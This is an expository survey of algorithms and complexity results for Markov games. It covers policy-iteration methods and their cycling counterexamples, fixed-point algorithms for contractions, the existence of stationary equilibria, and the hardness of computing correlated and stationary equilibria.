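Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published the first such method for Markov games in 1966. Starting from a guess v, their method solves the matrix games and keeps only Row's policy. It then finds Column's best response to that policy, which is a single-player problem, and uses the resulting values as the next guess. From the second round on, Row's guaranteed value never falls, and each new guess is at least as close to v* as a value iteration step from the same guess would be. However, each round requires solving a whole Markov decision process, and this extra work can be wasted. In the example above, Column's best response is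 always to play right, which ends the game at once, so the method produces 0.500, 0.556 and 0.561, the same values as value iteration.

In 1969, M. A. Pollatschek and B. Avi-Itzhak proposed an evaluation that takes less computation. It holds *both* players' new policies fixed and solves one set of linear equations for their joint value. This amounts to Newton's method, which replaces a curve with its tangent and moves to where the tangent crosses zero. In the example, it gives 0.5714 and then 0.561555, which is within 0.000003 of v* after two rounds, while value iteration needs six rounds to get that close.

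Newton's method can also overshoot forever, as J. van der Wal showed in 1978. This happens in a game with one nonterminal state and γ = 3/4. If Row plays top, Row pays Column 1 and play continues. If Row plays bottom, Column either ends the game without payment (left) or pays 1 to Row and continues (right). The value is 0, because Row can play bottom and Column can play left. Suppose the guess for the value is 4.

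- The top row of the matrix is (2, 2) and the bottom row is (0, 4). Row's optimal choice is top, and if it plays top forever its value is −4.
- With −4 as the new guess, the rows are (−4, −4) and (0, −2). Row now prefers bottom and Column prefers right, and if they keep this up Row's value is 4.

The method is now back where it started. Each player's choice makes sense only if the other's behaviour produces the old guess, but their joint policy produces a different value. The Hoffman–Karp method avoids this because Column replies to Row's policy. Once Row switches to bottom, Column's best response is to play left, which gives the correct value of 0.

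Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski tried to repair the Newton-like method in 1991. They kept its direction but shortened the step until the sum of squared residuals fell by enough. If every step lowers that sum, the method cannot return to an earlier guess. Badger and colleagues found that such a step may not exist. Their counterexample has three states and γ = 0.6. In state 1, Column chooses whether to go to state 2, where Row loses 1/2 per turn forever, or to state 3, where Row gains 1/2 per turn forever. With a starting guess of 0 everywhere, the two moves look equally good to Column, so the algorithm may select the move to state 3. Any step in the resulting direction lowers the guess for state 2 and raises it for state 3. Column then prefers state 2, and the sum of squared residuals rises however short the step is, so the algorithm keeps shortening its first step without ever taking it.

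The repair fails because the sum of squared residuals has no well-defined slope at a guess where a player is indifferent, and the 1991 proof assumed that a workable step was always available. Only Column has a choice in this counterexample, so the repair can fail even on a one-player problem.

### The residual-conditioned method

Badger and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard, residual conditioned policy iteration. Each round computes the Newton-like guess and accepts it if its residual is at most γ times that of the old guess. Otherwise, the method either discards the new guess and takes an ordinary value iteration step from the old one, or applies T to the new guess until its residual meets this condition. Apart from rounding errors in solving the matrix games, the residual then falls by at least the factor γ in every round, so the number of rounds never exceeds the bound for value iteration.

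In the cycling game, the discarding version again starts from 4, where the residual is 2. The proposed guess of −4 also has a residual of 2, so the method discards it and moves to T(4) = 2. The next proposed guess is again −4, so the method discards it and moves to 0.5. There the players choose bottom and left, the proposed guess is 0, and the method finishes in three rounds.

The researchers timed the methods on randomly generated zero-sum games. The small games had 20 to 100 states and γ up to 0.99, and the large games had 200 to 1,000 states and γ up to 0.999. They didn't run the slower methods on the large games, except for value iteration, which they gave extra time.

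| Method | Small games, median seconds | Large games, median seconds | Always converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | yes |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | not run | yes |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | no |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | no |
| Residual-conditioned | 0.3 | 2.3 | yes |

So the safeguard adds almost no computing time, and on the large games the method is about 110 times as fast as value iteration. The paper overstates its lead over other convergent methods as "several orders of magnitude", since on small games it is less than twice as fast as Hoffman–Karp. The researchers also tested robust decision problems, in which an imagined opponent picks the transition probabilities within set limits. The safeguarded method was about 280 times as fast as value iteration on large inventory problems but only twice as fast on large gambling problems, where the effect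 of a distant reward moves back through the states one step at a time. The Newton-like method cycled on some of the inventory problems, so this failure also occurs outside constructed examples.

### How the difficulty depends on the discount factor

All these guarantees weaken as γ approaches 1. For a fixed γ, value iteration takes polynomial time, since the number of steps grows only logarithmically as the required gap shrinks. When γ is part of the input, however, value iteration takes time exponential in the length of the input in the worst case. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ can be stored in about 50 binary digits, but the bound for a gap of 0.01 is then more than 10¹⁶ steps.

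Discount factors this extreme arise from games without discounting. In a simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992, a token moves around a graph. Row chooses the move at some vertices, Column at others, and chance at the rest, and Row wins if the token reaches a target. Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026) explain in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* that one can solve such a game by finding the fixed point of a contraction, but 1/(1 − γ) may be exponential in the size of the game. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for simple stochastic games became a well-known open problem. For decades the best algorithms used randomness and took about 2^(√n log n) time for n vertices.

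Recent progress came from studying Shapley's operator only as a contraction, without using the rest of the game's structure. The operator maps a list of d numbers, one per state, to another such list. Suppose an algorithm can evaluate such a map at any point but knows only that the map never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. The problem is to determine how long the algorithm takes to find a point that the map moves by at most ε.

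Soleymani and Farina (2026) review the earlier results in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2024 that about d² log(1/ε) evaluations are enough, and later reduced this to d log(1/ε), but choosing where to evaluate took exponential time. In 2025 Eleni Batziou and colleagues placed the version for monotone maps, which covers Shapley's operator, in the complexity class UEOPL (unique end of potential line). In these problems, a path leads to the only solution, and a score that rises along the path gives the direction. The path can be exponentially long, so membership in UEOPL does not provide a fast algorithm, but it makes it very unlikely that approximating the value is NP-hard (at least as hard as problems such as the travelling salesman).

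In April 2026, Feodorov and Haslebacher reduced the computation needed to choose the evaluation points. Their algorithm keeps a region that contains the fixed point and evaluates the map near the region's centre. The direction in which the map moves the evaluated point rules out part of the region. Finding an exact centre takes a lot of computation, so they use an approximate one, which removes a smaller but still guaranteed share of the volume. They then split a large problem into smaller ones to balance the number of evaluations against the computation between evaluations. This gave the first deterministic algorithm for simple stochastic games that takes less than exponential time.

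In October 2026 Soleymani and Farina reduced the time to quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of a logarithm. Their algorithm encloses the fixed point in a cube. In every round, for each coordinate, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards by an eighth of the side, so 104 rounds shrink the side to a millionth of its original length. The face it moves must not be too close to the fixed point. To find such a face, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves, solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each, and checks in which direction the map moves the combined point. This test is reliable only for faces extremely close to or far from the fixed point, so the algorithm shifts the faces slightly, repeats the test many times and takes a weighted majority vote, a technique known in machine learning as boosting.

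### A polynomial-time algorithm

About a month after the quasipolynomial bound, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) proved in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that an approximate fixed point can be found in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε). They adapted a construction from OpenAI's November paper on linear programming. It uses only one fact about a contraction: in the coordinate where the current point is furthest from the fixed point, the map always moves the point in the right direction. That coordinate is unknown, so the algorithm maintains a very large collection of guesses, gives more weight to those that the observed directions support, and combines the results by taking medians.

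| Algorithm | Time to find an approximate fixed point | Exponent for 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Batziou and colleagues, 2025 (monotone maps) | log(1/ε) to the power d/3 | about 3,330 |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | log(1/ε) to the power √d log d | about 1,330 |
| Soleymani and Farina | log(1/ε) to the power log² d | about 177 |
| Lu and colleagues | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) | does not grow with d |

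The table ignores constants in the exponents and takes logarithms of d to base 2.

Lu and colleagues do not discuss Shapley's simultaneous-move games, but their result implies that the values of these games can be approximated in polynomial time. Soleymani and Farina had already noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for contractions would have this consequence and would also settle the complexity of Condon's games. The error in the value is at most the residual divided by 1 − γ, so even for γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ the algorithm needs only about 50 extra binary digits of accuracy. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information (turn-based games) among that month's AI-driven results.

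Lu and colleagues also obtain a stronger result for turn-based games without chance moves. They keep one policy for each player and compute what each policy guarantees, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the value. Each round at least halves the largest distance between the bounds. The number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the graph and does not depend on γ or the rewards. With k chance vertices, the exponent grows like 2ᵏ, so this stronger guarantee is useful only when k is small.

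A discount factor close to 1 is no longer an obstacle in principle to approximating the value of a zero-sum game. But the fixed-point algorithm uses up to about d⁶⁰ evaluations, which is 10⁶⁰ for a game with ten states, so it is not a reason to replace the methods timed above.

### Approximate and exact values

The value of a turn-based game with rational data can be computed exactly. It is a rational number with a denominator of bounded length, so one can approximate it closely enough and then round. This method can fail when players move simultaneously, because the value may be irrational. In the worked example, it is (√17 − 3)/2. An exact algorithm can then at most answer questions such as whether the value is at least 0.56, and it may need a very large number of digits when the value is extremely close to the threshold.

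In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) study this difficulty for simultaneous-move games in which Row maximises either its chance of reaching a target or its long-run average reward. They prove that comparing the value with a threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether an integer defined by a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Repeated squaring can give the integer exponentially many digits, and no polynomial-time method for PosSLP is known.

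Even approximating the value is harder in these undiscounted games. A discounted value can approximate the long-run average, but the required γ may be so close to 1 that writing it down takes exponentially many digits, and the new fixed-point algorithm cannot handle such a γ. Near-optimal policies can also need probabilities too small to write out in full. Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless prove that approximating the value belongs to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and for which a computer can check a proposed one in polynomial time. Earlier proofs needed a more powerful checker. It remains open whether an algorithm can also find the approximation in polynomial time for games with simultaneous moves and no discounting.

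## Stationary equilibrium when interests are mixed: why it exists and what it guarantees

Shapley's operator relies on the fact that every equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game has the same value. When interests are mixed, the matrix game in a state may be like the stag hunt, whose equilibria are worth 4 or 3 to each hunter, so the state has no unique value for the operator to use. An equilibrium in stationary policies still exists, but the proof is different and the equilibrium guarantees the players less than in a zero-sum game.

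### The theorem and its proof

Every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, and the same policies form an equilibrium from every starting state. Fink proved this in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964), as did Takahashi in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964). Fink lets each player have its own discount factor. Takahashi also allows infinitely many actions, as long as the action sets are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions.

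Fink's proof looks for a joint policy that is a best response to itself. Start with any joint policy π.

1. Hold the other players' policies fixed, so that player i faces a Markov decision process. The best values it can reach, vᵢ(s), are the only solution of vᵢ(s) = max over aᵢ of [r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) vᵢ(s′)]. The solution is unique because the right-hand side is a contraction, for the same reason as Shapley's operator.
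2. In each state, mark the actions that attain the maximum. Let B(π) be the set of joint policies in which every player uses only its marked actions. Against π, each such policy of player i earns vᵢ(s) from every state s, so it is a best response.
3. The set B(π) is never empty. It is also convex, because the average of two mixtures of marked actions is again a mixture of marked actions.
4. A small change in π changes r̄ᵢ, P̄ᵢ and vᵢ only slightly, so an action that was clearly worse than the best one remains worse. It follows that if a sequence of joint policies converges and so do their best responses, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit.
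5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers maps that assign a non-empty convex subset to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set. If the map has the limit property of step 4, some point belongs to its own subset. Here that point is a joint policy π* in B(π*), so every player is already playing a best response.

The convexity in step 3 depends on step 2 requiring a policy to be optimal from every state. A player's value is not concave in its own policy, so the policies that are optimal from one particular state need not form a convex set. For example, suppose γ = 3/4 and a single player in state A can either take a reward of 3/4 and end the game, or move to state B, where it can take a reward of 1 or leave it before the game ends. From A, the policy "take the 3/4, but leave the 1 in B" is worth 3/4, and so is "move to B and take the 1". Averaging the two policies in each state gives a policy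 worth only 9/16 from A, so the policies that are optimal from A do not form a convex set. Step 2 excludes the first policy because it is not optimal from B.

The equilibrium also withstands deviations that use memory, because history is of no use to a player whose opponents all follow stationary policies.

Without discounting, the proof fails because a small change in a policy can make its value jump. Suppose a player in a state with reward 0 moves with probability x at each step to a state that gives reward 1 forever. The player's long-run average reward is 1 for every positive x, but 0 for x = 0. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) describes a finite turn-based game in which each of two players wants play to remain forever in their own set of states. The game has stationary ε-equilibria but no exact stationary equilibrium. For long-run average rewards, Flesch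 and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, recount Nicolas Vieille's proof that two-player games always have an ε-equilibrium, though not necessarily a stationary one. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists the case of three or more players as still open.

### Proofs that use an ordinary function

Kakutani's theorem concerns maps whose values are sets. MIT's *Stochastic Games Supplement* instead adapts a map that Nash used for matrix games. In every state, each player adds to the probability of each action its advantage, if that is positive, and then rescales:

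π′ᵢ(aᵢ | s) = [πᵢ(aᵢ | s) + max(0, Āᵢ(s, aᵢ))] / [1 + Σ max(0, Āᵢ(s, b))]

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some joint policy unchanged. At that policy, a player's average advantage in each state is zero, so at least one action that it uses has no positive advantage. The numerator for this action is just its old probability, and the probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1. No action then has a positive advantage, which is the test for a best response.

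In 2026 Barakat and colleagues gave a proof based on gradients. It uses an update in which each player moves its policy a short step in the direction that raises its own value fastest, then replaces the result with the nearest valid policy. By Brouwer's theorem again, this update has a fixed point, where no player can improve to first order. If every state has a positive starting probability, gradient domination makes the fixed point a Nash equilibrium. The proof also covers goals that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting all states evenly or imitating an expert's pattern of visits. Fink's argument does not apply to such goals because the best responses may not form a convex set.

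Brouwer's theorem shows that each map has a fixed point, but applying either map repeatedly may not converge to one.

### Equilibrium from every state

The equilibrium in Fink and Takahashi's theorem is Markov perfect because it is an equilibrium from every starting state. An equilibrium from a single starting state may not be Markov perfect, as we saw in the keep-or-send game.

If play can start in any state, a policy profile that is an exact equilibrium on average over starting states is also an equilibrium from every state. Given the others' policies, each player has a single policy that is best from all states at once, so a player whose policy is suboptimal from some state could also gain on average by switching to it. An approximate equilibrium on average can be a worse approximation from individual states. If a player could gain ε on average, it could gain up to ε/μ(s) from state s,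 where μ(s) is the probability of starting there. In Littman's soccer game with all 760 boards equally likely as starting states, a player who could gain 0.001 on average could gain up to 0.76 from one board.

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, writes that economists look for stationary equilibria partly because simple rules are easier to carry out. A stationary equilibrium can also be checked one state at a time. Each state s defines a matrix game in which player i's payoff from joint action a is rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′), where Vᵢ is player i's value under the joint policy being checked. The policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when it plays a Nash equilibrium in every one of these games. If it plays only ε-equilibria, Levy notes, no player can gain more than ε/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is 10ε for γ = 0.9.

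### Several equilibria with different values

Suppose two farmers share a canal that is either clear or silted. Each season, each farmer either works on the canal or rests. A farmer who rests gets 1, and a clear canal gives each farmer 2. The canal will be clear next season only if both work now. The discount factor is γ = 3/4.

If both farmers always work, each one's value is 2/(1 − 3/4) = 8 from a clear canal and 3/4 × 8 = 6 from a silted one. Resting once would give a farmer 3 + 3/4 × 6 = 7.5 from a clear canal and 1 + 3/4 × 6 = 5.5 from a silted one, so neither farmer gains by resting. Both always resting is also an equilibrium, because one farmer working alone achieves nothing. These are two of the game's four deterministic equilibria.

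| When both farmers work | Each farmer's value, silted canal | Each farmer's value, clear canal |
|---|---|---|
| never | 4 | 6 |
| only when it is silted | 5.14 | 6.86 |
| only when it is clear | 4 | 8 |
| always | 6 | 8 |

If they work only when the canal is clear, they will maintain a clear canal forever but never repair a silted one, so their long-run prospects depend entirely on the canal's initial state.

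There are also five equilibria in which the farmers randomise in at least one state. For example, each farmer can work with probability 2/3 in both states. This gives 4 and 6, the same as never working, because a farmer who randomises must be indifferent between working and resting.

Unlike optimal policies in a zero-sum game, the farmers' policies from different equilibria can't always be combined to form another equilibrium. If one farmer always works and the other never does, a silted canal stays silted, and the first farmer gets a value of 0, when resting would give 4. Averaging the policies also fails, because if both farmers work half the time, each is too unlikely to work for the other to do better by working than by resting. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that the farmers will settle on the same one.

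### Randomised and irrational equilibria

The keep-or-send game showed that a turn-based game with mixed interests may have no deterministic stationary equilibrium, even with two players. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) proves that two-player turn-based games with rational data always have a rational stationary equilibrium, but three-player games may not.

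The difference between two and three players comes from how many values each player's mix has to set. When player 2 mixes among its best actions, it can give player 1 any value between the lowest and highest that those actions yield for player 1. One can therefore solve piecewise linear conditions for the equilibrium values first, then find probabilities that produce them. With three players, each player's mix has to produce the right values for two other players at once.

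Hansen and Nie's three-player game still has no deterministic stationary equilibrium when the rewards are smaller than theirs. Suppose the players take turns in a circle, with γ = 1/2. The player whose turn it is either passes, which earns nothing, or stops the game. Stopping earns that player 1 and the previous player in the circle 4, while the remaining player gets nothing. Each player prefers to pass if the next player will stop, and to stop otherwise. In a deterministic equilibrium, passing and stopping would therefore have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three players.

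If everyone passes with probability x, a player is indifferent when

1 = ½ × 4 × (1 − x) + ⅛ × x²

The left side is the reward for stopping. On the right, either the next player stops, with probability 1 − x, or both other players pass, with probability x², and the turn comes back after three steps. The solution is x = 8 − 2√14, about 0.517, and by Hansen and Nie's argument there is no other stationary equilibrium. Because x is irrational, a computer that stores policies as fractions can only approximate this equilibrium.

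### Infinitely many states

Fink notes that his proof still works with countably many states if the rewards are bounded. But many economic models have a continuum of states, such as every possible price or stock of a resource, and the proof can then fail at step 4. For example, if two players alternate between left and right at the same points as the state increases from 0 to 1, their actions always match, however short the intervals. As the intervals shrink, the natural limit of each policy is to play left and right with equal probability in every state, but two players who do this independently match only half the time.

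Levy used a turn-based game with deterministic moves to show that the theorem itself fails. A state consists of an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs and a counter that determines whose turn it is. Each move deletes the first sign or ends the game. Roughly, the active player wants to make the same left-or-right choice as the next player if the first sign is a plus, and the opposite choice if it is a minus. Changing any one sign, however far along the sequence, would then reverse the first player's choice.

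No policy with a well-defined expected reward can behave like this. For almost all sequences, any such policy agrees with a rule that depends only on the first N signs, for some large N, and so not on sign N + 1. This outline leaves out players who are indifferent. Two states lead to each next state, and Levy chose the rewards so that the active player has a strict preference in at least one of those two states.

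Levy's game has finitely many players, because the same players return after a fixed number of turns. For small ε, it has no stationary ε-equilibrium, although it has equilibria that depend on history. Rounding a continuous state to a finite grid gives a game that has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem, but in a game like Levy's, no such equilibrium is a good approximate equilibrium of the original game, however fine the grid.

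Economists often rule out such games by assuming that transitions are noisy enough to be absolutely continuous, meaning that any set of states with probability zero under some fixed reference distribution also has probability zero under every transition. Stationary ε-equilibria then exist. Levy's 2013 paper included another example, meant to show that exact stationary equilibria may not exist even then, but its construction required a matrix game with properties that Andrew McLennan proved no matrix game can have. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) replaced it with an eight-player game by Levy that has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor.

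In the new game, the state is a number t between 0 and 1, and play either jumps to a random point between t and 1 or ends.

- Two pairs of players with opposed rewards influence whether play ends, so their choices reveal their expected future rewards.
- Two more players guess the direction of these expected rewards relative to a pair of axes, whose tilt varies with t as erratically as the path of a particle in Brownian motion.
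- The guesses determine the matrix game of the last two players, whose choices push the current rewards of the opposed pairs in the opposite direction to their future ones.

Expected future rewards change too smoothly to follow the tilt of the axes, so the guessers almost always have a definite best guess. Levy and McLennan show that a certain measure of the size of future rewards would then have to increase with t. This is a contradiction, because the measure is never negative and is zero at t = 1. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) shows that the game has no stationary equilibrium even if the first state is drawn from the reference distribution.

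He and Sun (2013), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of convexity. If the farmers expect values of 6 and 8 from next season, each equilibrium in a silted season is worth either 6 or 5.5 to each of them, and none is worth an amount in between. If both farmers used a public random signal to choose the equilibrium, their expected values could fall anywhere between 5.5 and 6, which is why stationary correlated equilibria exist under absolute continuity.

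He and Sun prove that an exact stationary equilibrium exists if part of the state is a random shock, such as the weather, and past states and actions affect its distribution only in a limited way. The shock can replace the signal because players can use different equilibria in different weather. Before the weather is known, only the average payoff matters, and the possible averages form a convex set.

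Approximate equilibria require weaker assumptions. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) derives them from finite versions of the game, without assuming a reference distribution, if the probability of landing in any given set of states varies continuously. Levy's turn-based game violates this condition because its moves are deterministic, so a slight change of state can shift all the probability from one set to another. Existence is much easier to prove in zero-sum games because the value changes continuously with the state, whereas equilibrium values in games with mixed interests can jump.

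## Correlated equilibria and the difficulty of computing stationary ones

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. If they can base their actions on a shared random signal, more equilibria become possible. These are called correlated equilibria, and in a matrix game finding one is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. In a Markov game this advantage remains when the joint policy may change from step to step, but disappears when the joint policy has to be stationary.

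### A shared signal in a matrix game

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. A driver who waits gets 0, a driver who crosses alone gets 3, and each driver gets −6 if they collide.

| | Column goes | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes** | −6, −6 | 3, 0 |
| **Row waits** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. Row can go while Column waits, Column can go while Row waits, or each driver can independently go with probability 1/3. Only the third is symmetric, but it gives each driver an expected payoff of 0, and the drivers collide with probability 1/9.

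A traffic light does better by showing green to one driver, chosen by a fair coin toss, and red to the other. Each driver's expected payoff is then 1.5. Neither driver gains by ignoring the light, because a driver with a green light gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, and a driver with a red light would cause a collision by going.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions such that no player gains by disobeying its recommended action after seeing it, provided the others obey theirs. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker concept, which requires only that no player gains by committing to a fixed action before seeing its recommendation, again provided the others obey theirs.

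When a player has only two actions, the two tests are the same for that player, because always going differs from obeying the light only when the light is red. With three actions they can differ. Suppose each driver can also park, which costs that driver 1 and otherwise works like waiting. The signal sends one driver across as before, but tells the other to park one time in ten and to wait otherwise. Each driver's expected payoff is then 1.45. A driver who opts out gets 0 by always waiting and −1.5 by always going, so the distribution is a CCE. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to park would do better to wait.

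Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Finding a CCE is therefore never harder than finding either of the others, and a proof that CCEs are hard to find also shows that the other two are.

### Linear programs and regret

Let a be the probability that both drivers go, b that only Row goes, c that only Column goes, and d that both wait. Row obeys a green light if −6a + 3b ≥ 0 and a red light if −6c + 3d ≤ 0. Together with Column's two conditions, this gives

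a ≤ b/2, a ≤ c/2, d ≤ 2b, d ≤ 2c

All four conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities, as they are in any matrix game, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, or the one with the highest total payoff. The conditions for a CCE are also linear. A Nash equilibrium also requires the joint probabilities to be products of the players' separate probabilities. That requirement is not linear, and the average of two Nash equilibria usually violates it.

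Players can also reach a CCE by learning. A player's regret after T rounds is the total its best fixed action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus the total it did earn. If every player's regret is at most εT, then picking one of the T rounds uniformly at random and recommending the joint action played in that round gives an ε-CCE. This is because a player who opts out and plays a fixed action instead gains, in expectation, at most its regret divided by T, which is at most ε.

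Simple rules keep regret low whatever the other players do. The multiplicative-weights method gives each action a weight, multiplies it after every round by a factor that grows with what the action would have earned, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With A actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average expected regret after T rounds is at most √(ln A / (2T)), so with five actions about 8,050 rounds are enough for an average of 0.01. The method also avoids listing the joint actions. With ten players and five actions each, a linear program over joint actions has 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million unknowns, whereas the learners keep 50 weights in total.

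Low regret about fixed actions does not guarantee a correlated equilibrium, although Garrido-Merchán notes that people often say self-play reaches one. A driver who followed the parking signal would have no regret about any fixed action but could still wish they had waited every time they parked. Reaching a correlated equilibrium also requires low regret about rules such as "wait whenever I parked".

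### Four kinds of joint policy

In a Markov game, a joint policy can draw a joint action from a correlated distribution at every visit to a state. A player who opts out chooses its own policy while the others continue to follow their recommendations. As before, this player faces a single-player problem, determined by the others' average behaviour in each state. The joint policy is an ε-CCE if no player can gain more than ε by opting out. The perfect version requires this from every state, while the weaker version requires it only on average over a given distribution of starting states.

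How hard it is to find such a policy depends on what information the joint policy can use. Suppose the two drivers meet at the crossing infinitely many times, with discount factor γ = 0.9.

- It can depend on the current state alone. Here, the light tosses a new coin every time, and each driver's value is 1.5/0.1 = 15.
- It can depend on the state and the step number. The light could then be green for Row at the first meeting and alternate afterwards, which is worth about 15.8 to Row and 14.2 to Column.
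- It can depend on the whole history. The light could favour whoever waited last time, and toss a coin after a collision.
- It can depend on the state and one shared draw at the start. A single toss could decide who gets the green light forever. One driver then gets 30 and the other 0, so each expects 15 before the toss.

All four arrangements are CCEs. In the last, each driver follows a stationary policy after the coin toss, but the joint policy isn't stationary because the toss links the drivers' behaviour across all their meetings. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* because whether a fast algorithm is available can depend on it.

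### Backward induction

Backward induction finds a CCE that depends on the state and the step number. One cuts off the game after H steps and works back from the end, as with any shortened game, but looks for a CCE rather than a Nash equilibrium in each matrix game. Let Vᵢ(s, h) be player i's value from state s at step h. The payoffs in state s at step h are then

rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′, h + 1)

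and Vᵢ(s, h) is player i's expected payoff in the CCE chosen for that matrix game.

The result is a CCE of the whole shortened game, by backward induction on the steps. Suppose no player can gain by opting out from step h + 1 onwards. A player who opts out at step h with action b then gets at most its reward at that step plus γ times Vᵢ at the next state, averaged over the others' actions. This average is the payoff from playing b in the matrix game above, which is at most Vᵢ(s, h) by the CCE condition.

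As with Nash equilibria, the result is also an approximate CCE of the endless game. The method solves one linear program per state and step. In a game the size of Littman's soccer but with mixed interests, each program has 25 unknowns.

The calculation may never settle on a single table of probabilities, however many steps one adds. In the keep-or-send game, only one player has a choice in each state, so each linear program picks that player's better action. Counting back from the last step, the players' choices are (keep, keep), (send, keep), (send, send), (keep, send) and then (keep, keep) again, which is the cycle of best responses described earlier. The choices cannot settle on one pair, because the values would then approach those of that pair and the pair would be an equilibrium from both states, which no deterministic pair is.

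In a stationary policy, the values used to choose actions in a state depend on the actions chosen in that same state on later visits. Backward induction removes this circularity by using a separate table for each visit.

### What PPAD-hardness means

NP-hardness, the usual test for a difficult problem, fits problems in which a solution may or may not exist. A stationary equilibrium always exists, and a computer can check one quickly. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* therefore concludes that finding an approximate one is very unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were NP-hard, then NP would equal co-NP, meaning that every "no" answer to an NP problem would have a short proof.

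PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by the same kind of argument. The argument concerns a map of 2ⁿ places joined by one-way roads, with at most one road into each place and at most one out. The map is too large to write down, but two small circuits compute the next and the previous place from any given place. The starting place has a road out and none in. Since the map is finite and roads never merge, the path from the starting place must end somewhere, so at least one other place begins or ends a path. The problem End of the Line asks for any such place. Following the path always finds one, but with n = 100 the path may contain about 10³⁰ places.

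A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time, and PPAD-hard if one can translate every problem in PPAD into it in polynomial time. A problem that is both is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem. Finding the fixed point of a contraction, which gives the values of a zero-sum game, is also in PPAD, and researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 2026. But nobody had shown that problem to be PPAD-hard, and unlike the paths in End of the Line, its paths come with a score that shows the direction of progress.

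*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium* proves that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is in PPAD. The proof starts from a version of Nash's map, whose fixed points are the equilibria. It divides the space of joint policies into small cells and defines paths between neighbouring cells that can end only where the map barely moves a policy. This requires that the map not stretch distances too much, and with n players, S states, at most A actions per player and rewards up to R, it stretches them by at most a factor of 9nS²A²R/(1 − γ)². For soccer at γ = 0.9, the factor is about 26 billion. A factor this large requires smaller cells, but writing down a cell's position then takes only a few more digits.

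### Stationary equilibria in turn-based games

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game, the one-state case, is PPAD-complete, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is at least that hard. This didn't settle how hard it is to find stationary CCEs, since CCEs are easy to find in matrix games. It also didn't settle the difficulty of turn-based games, where a single state is easy to solve because only one player has a choice.

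*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proved in 2022 that finding a perfect stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard, even in turn-based games with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant permitted error. Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford independently proved a similar result for stationary Nash equilibria, but the number of players in their games grows with the size of the problem.

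Both proofs start from generalised circuits, which *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) traces back to the original hardness proof for two-player matrix games. The gates of such a circuit add, subtract, scale and compare numbers between 0 and 1, and the wires may form loops. The task is to assign each wire a number so that every gate is satisfied to within a small error. Hansen and Nie explain that if every gate has its own small group of states with its own players, the number of players grows with the circuit. If each wire feeds at most two gates, five players can handle all the gates without interfering with one another, and an intricate colouring of the gates reduces this to two.

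Hansen and Nie replace this construction with a much simpler one, based on circuits whose wires they can divide between two players from the start. They show that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when values are normalised to lie between 0 and 1. This is the first such hardness result with an explicit ε. They also prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD, so this problem is PPAD-complete. Lemke's algorithm, which is similar to the simplex method for linear programs, can in principle find such an equilibrium.

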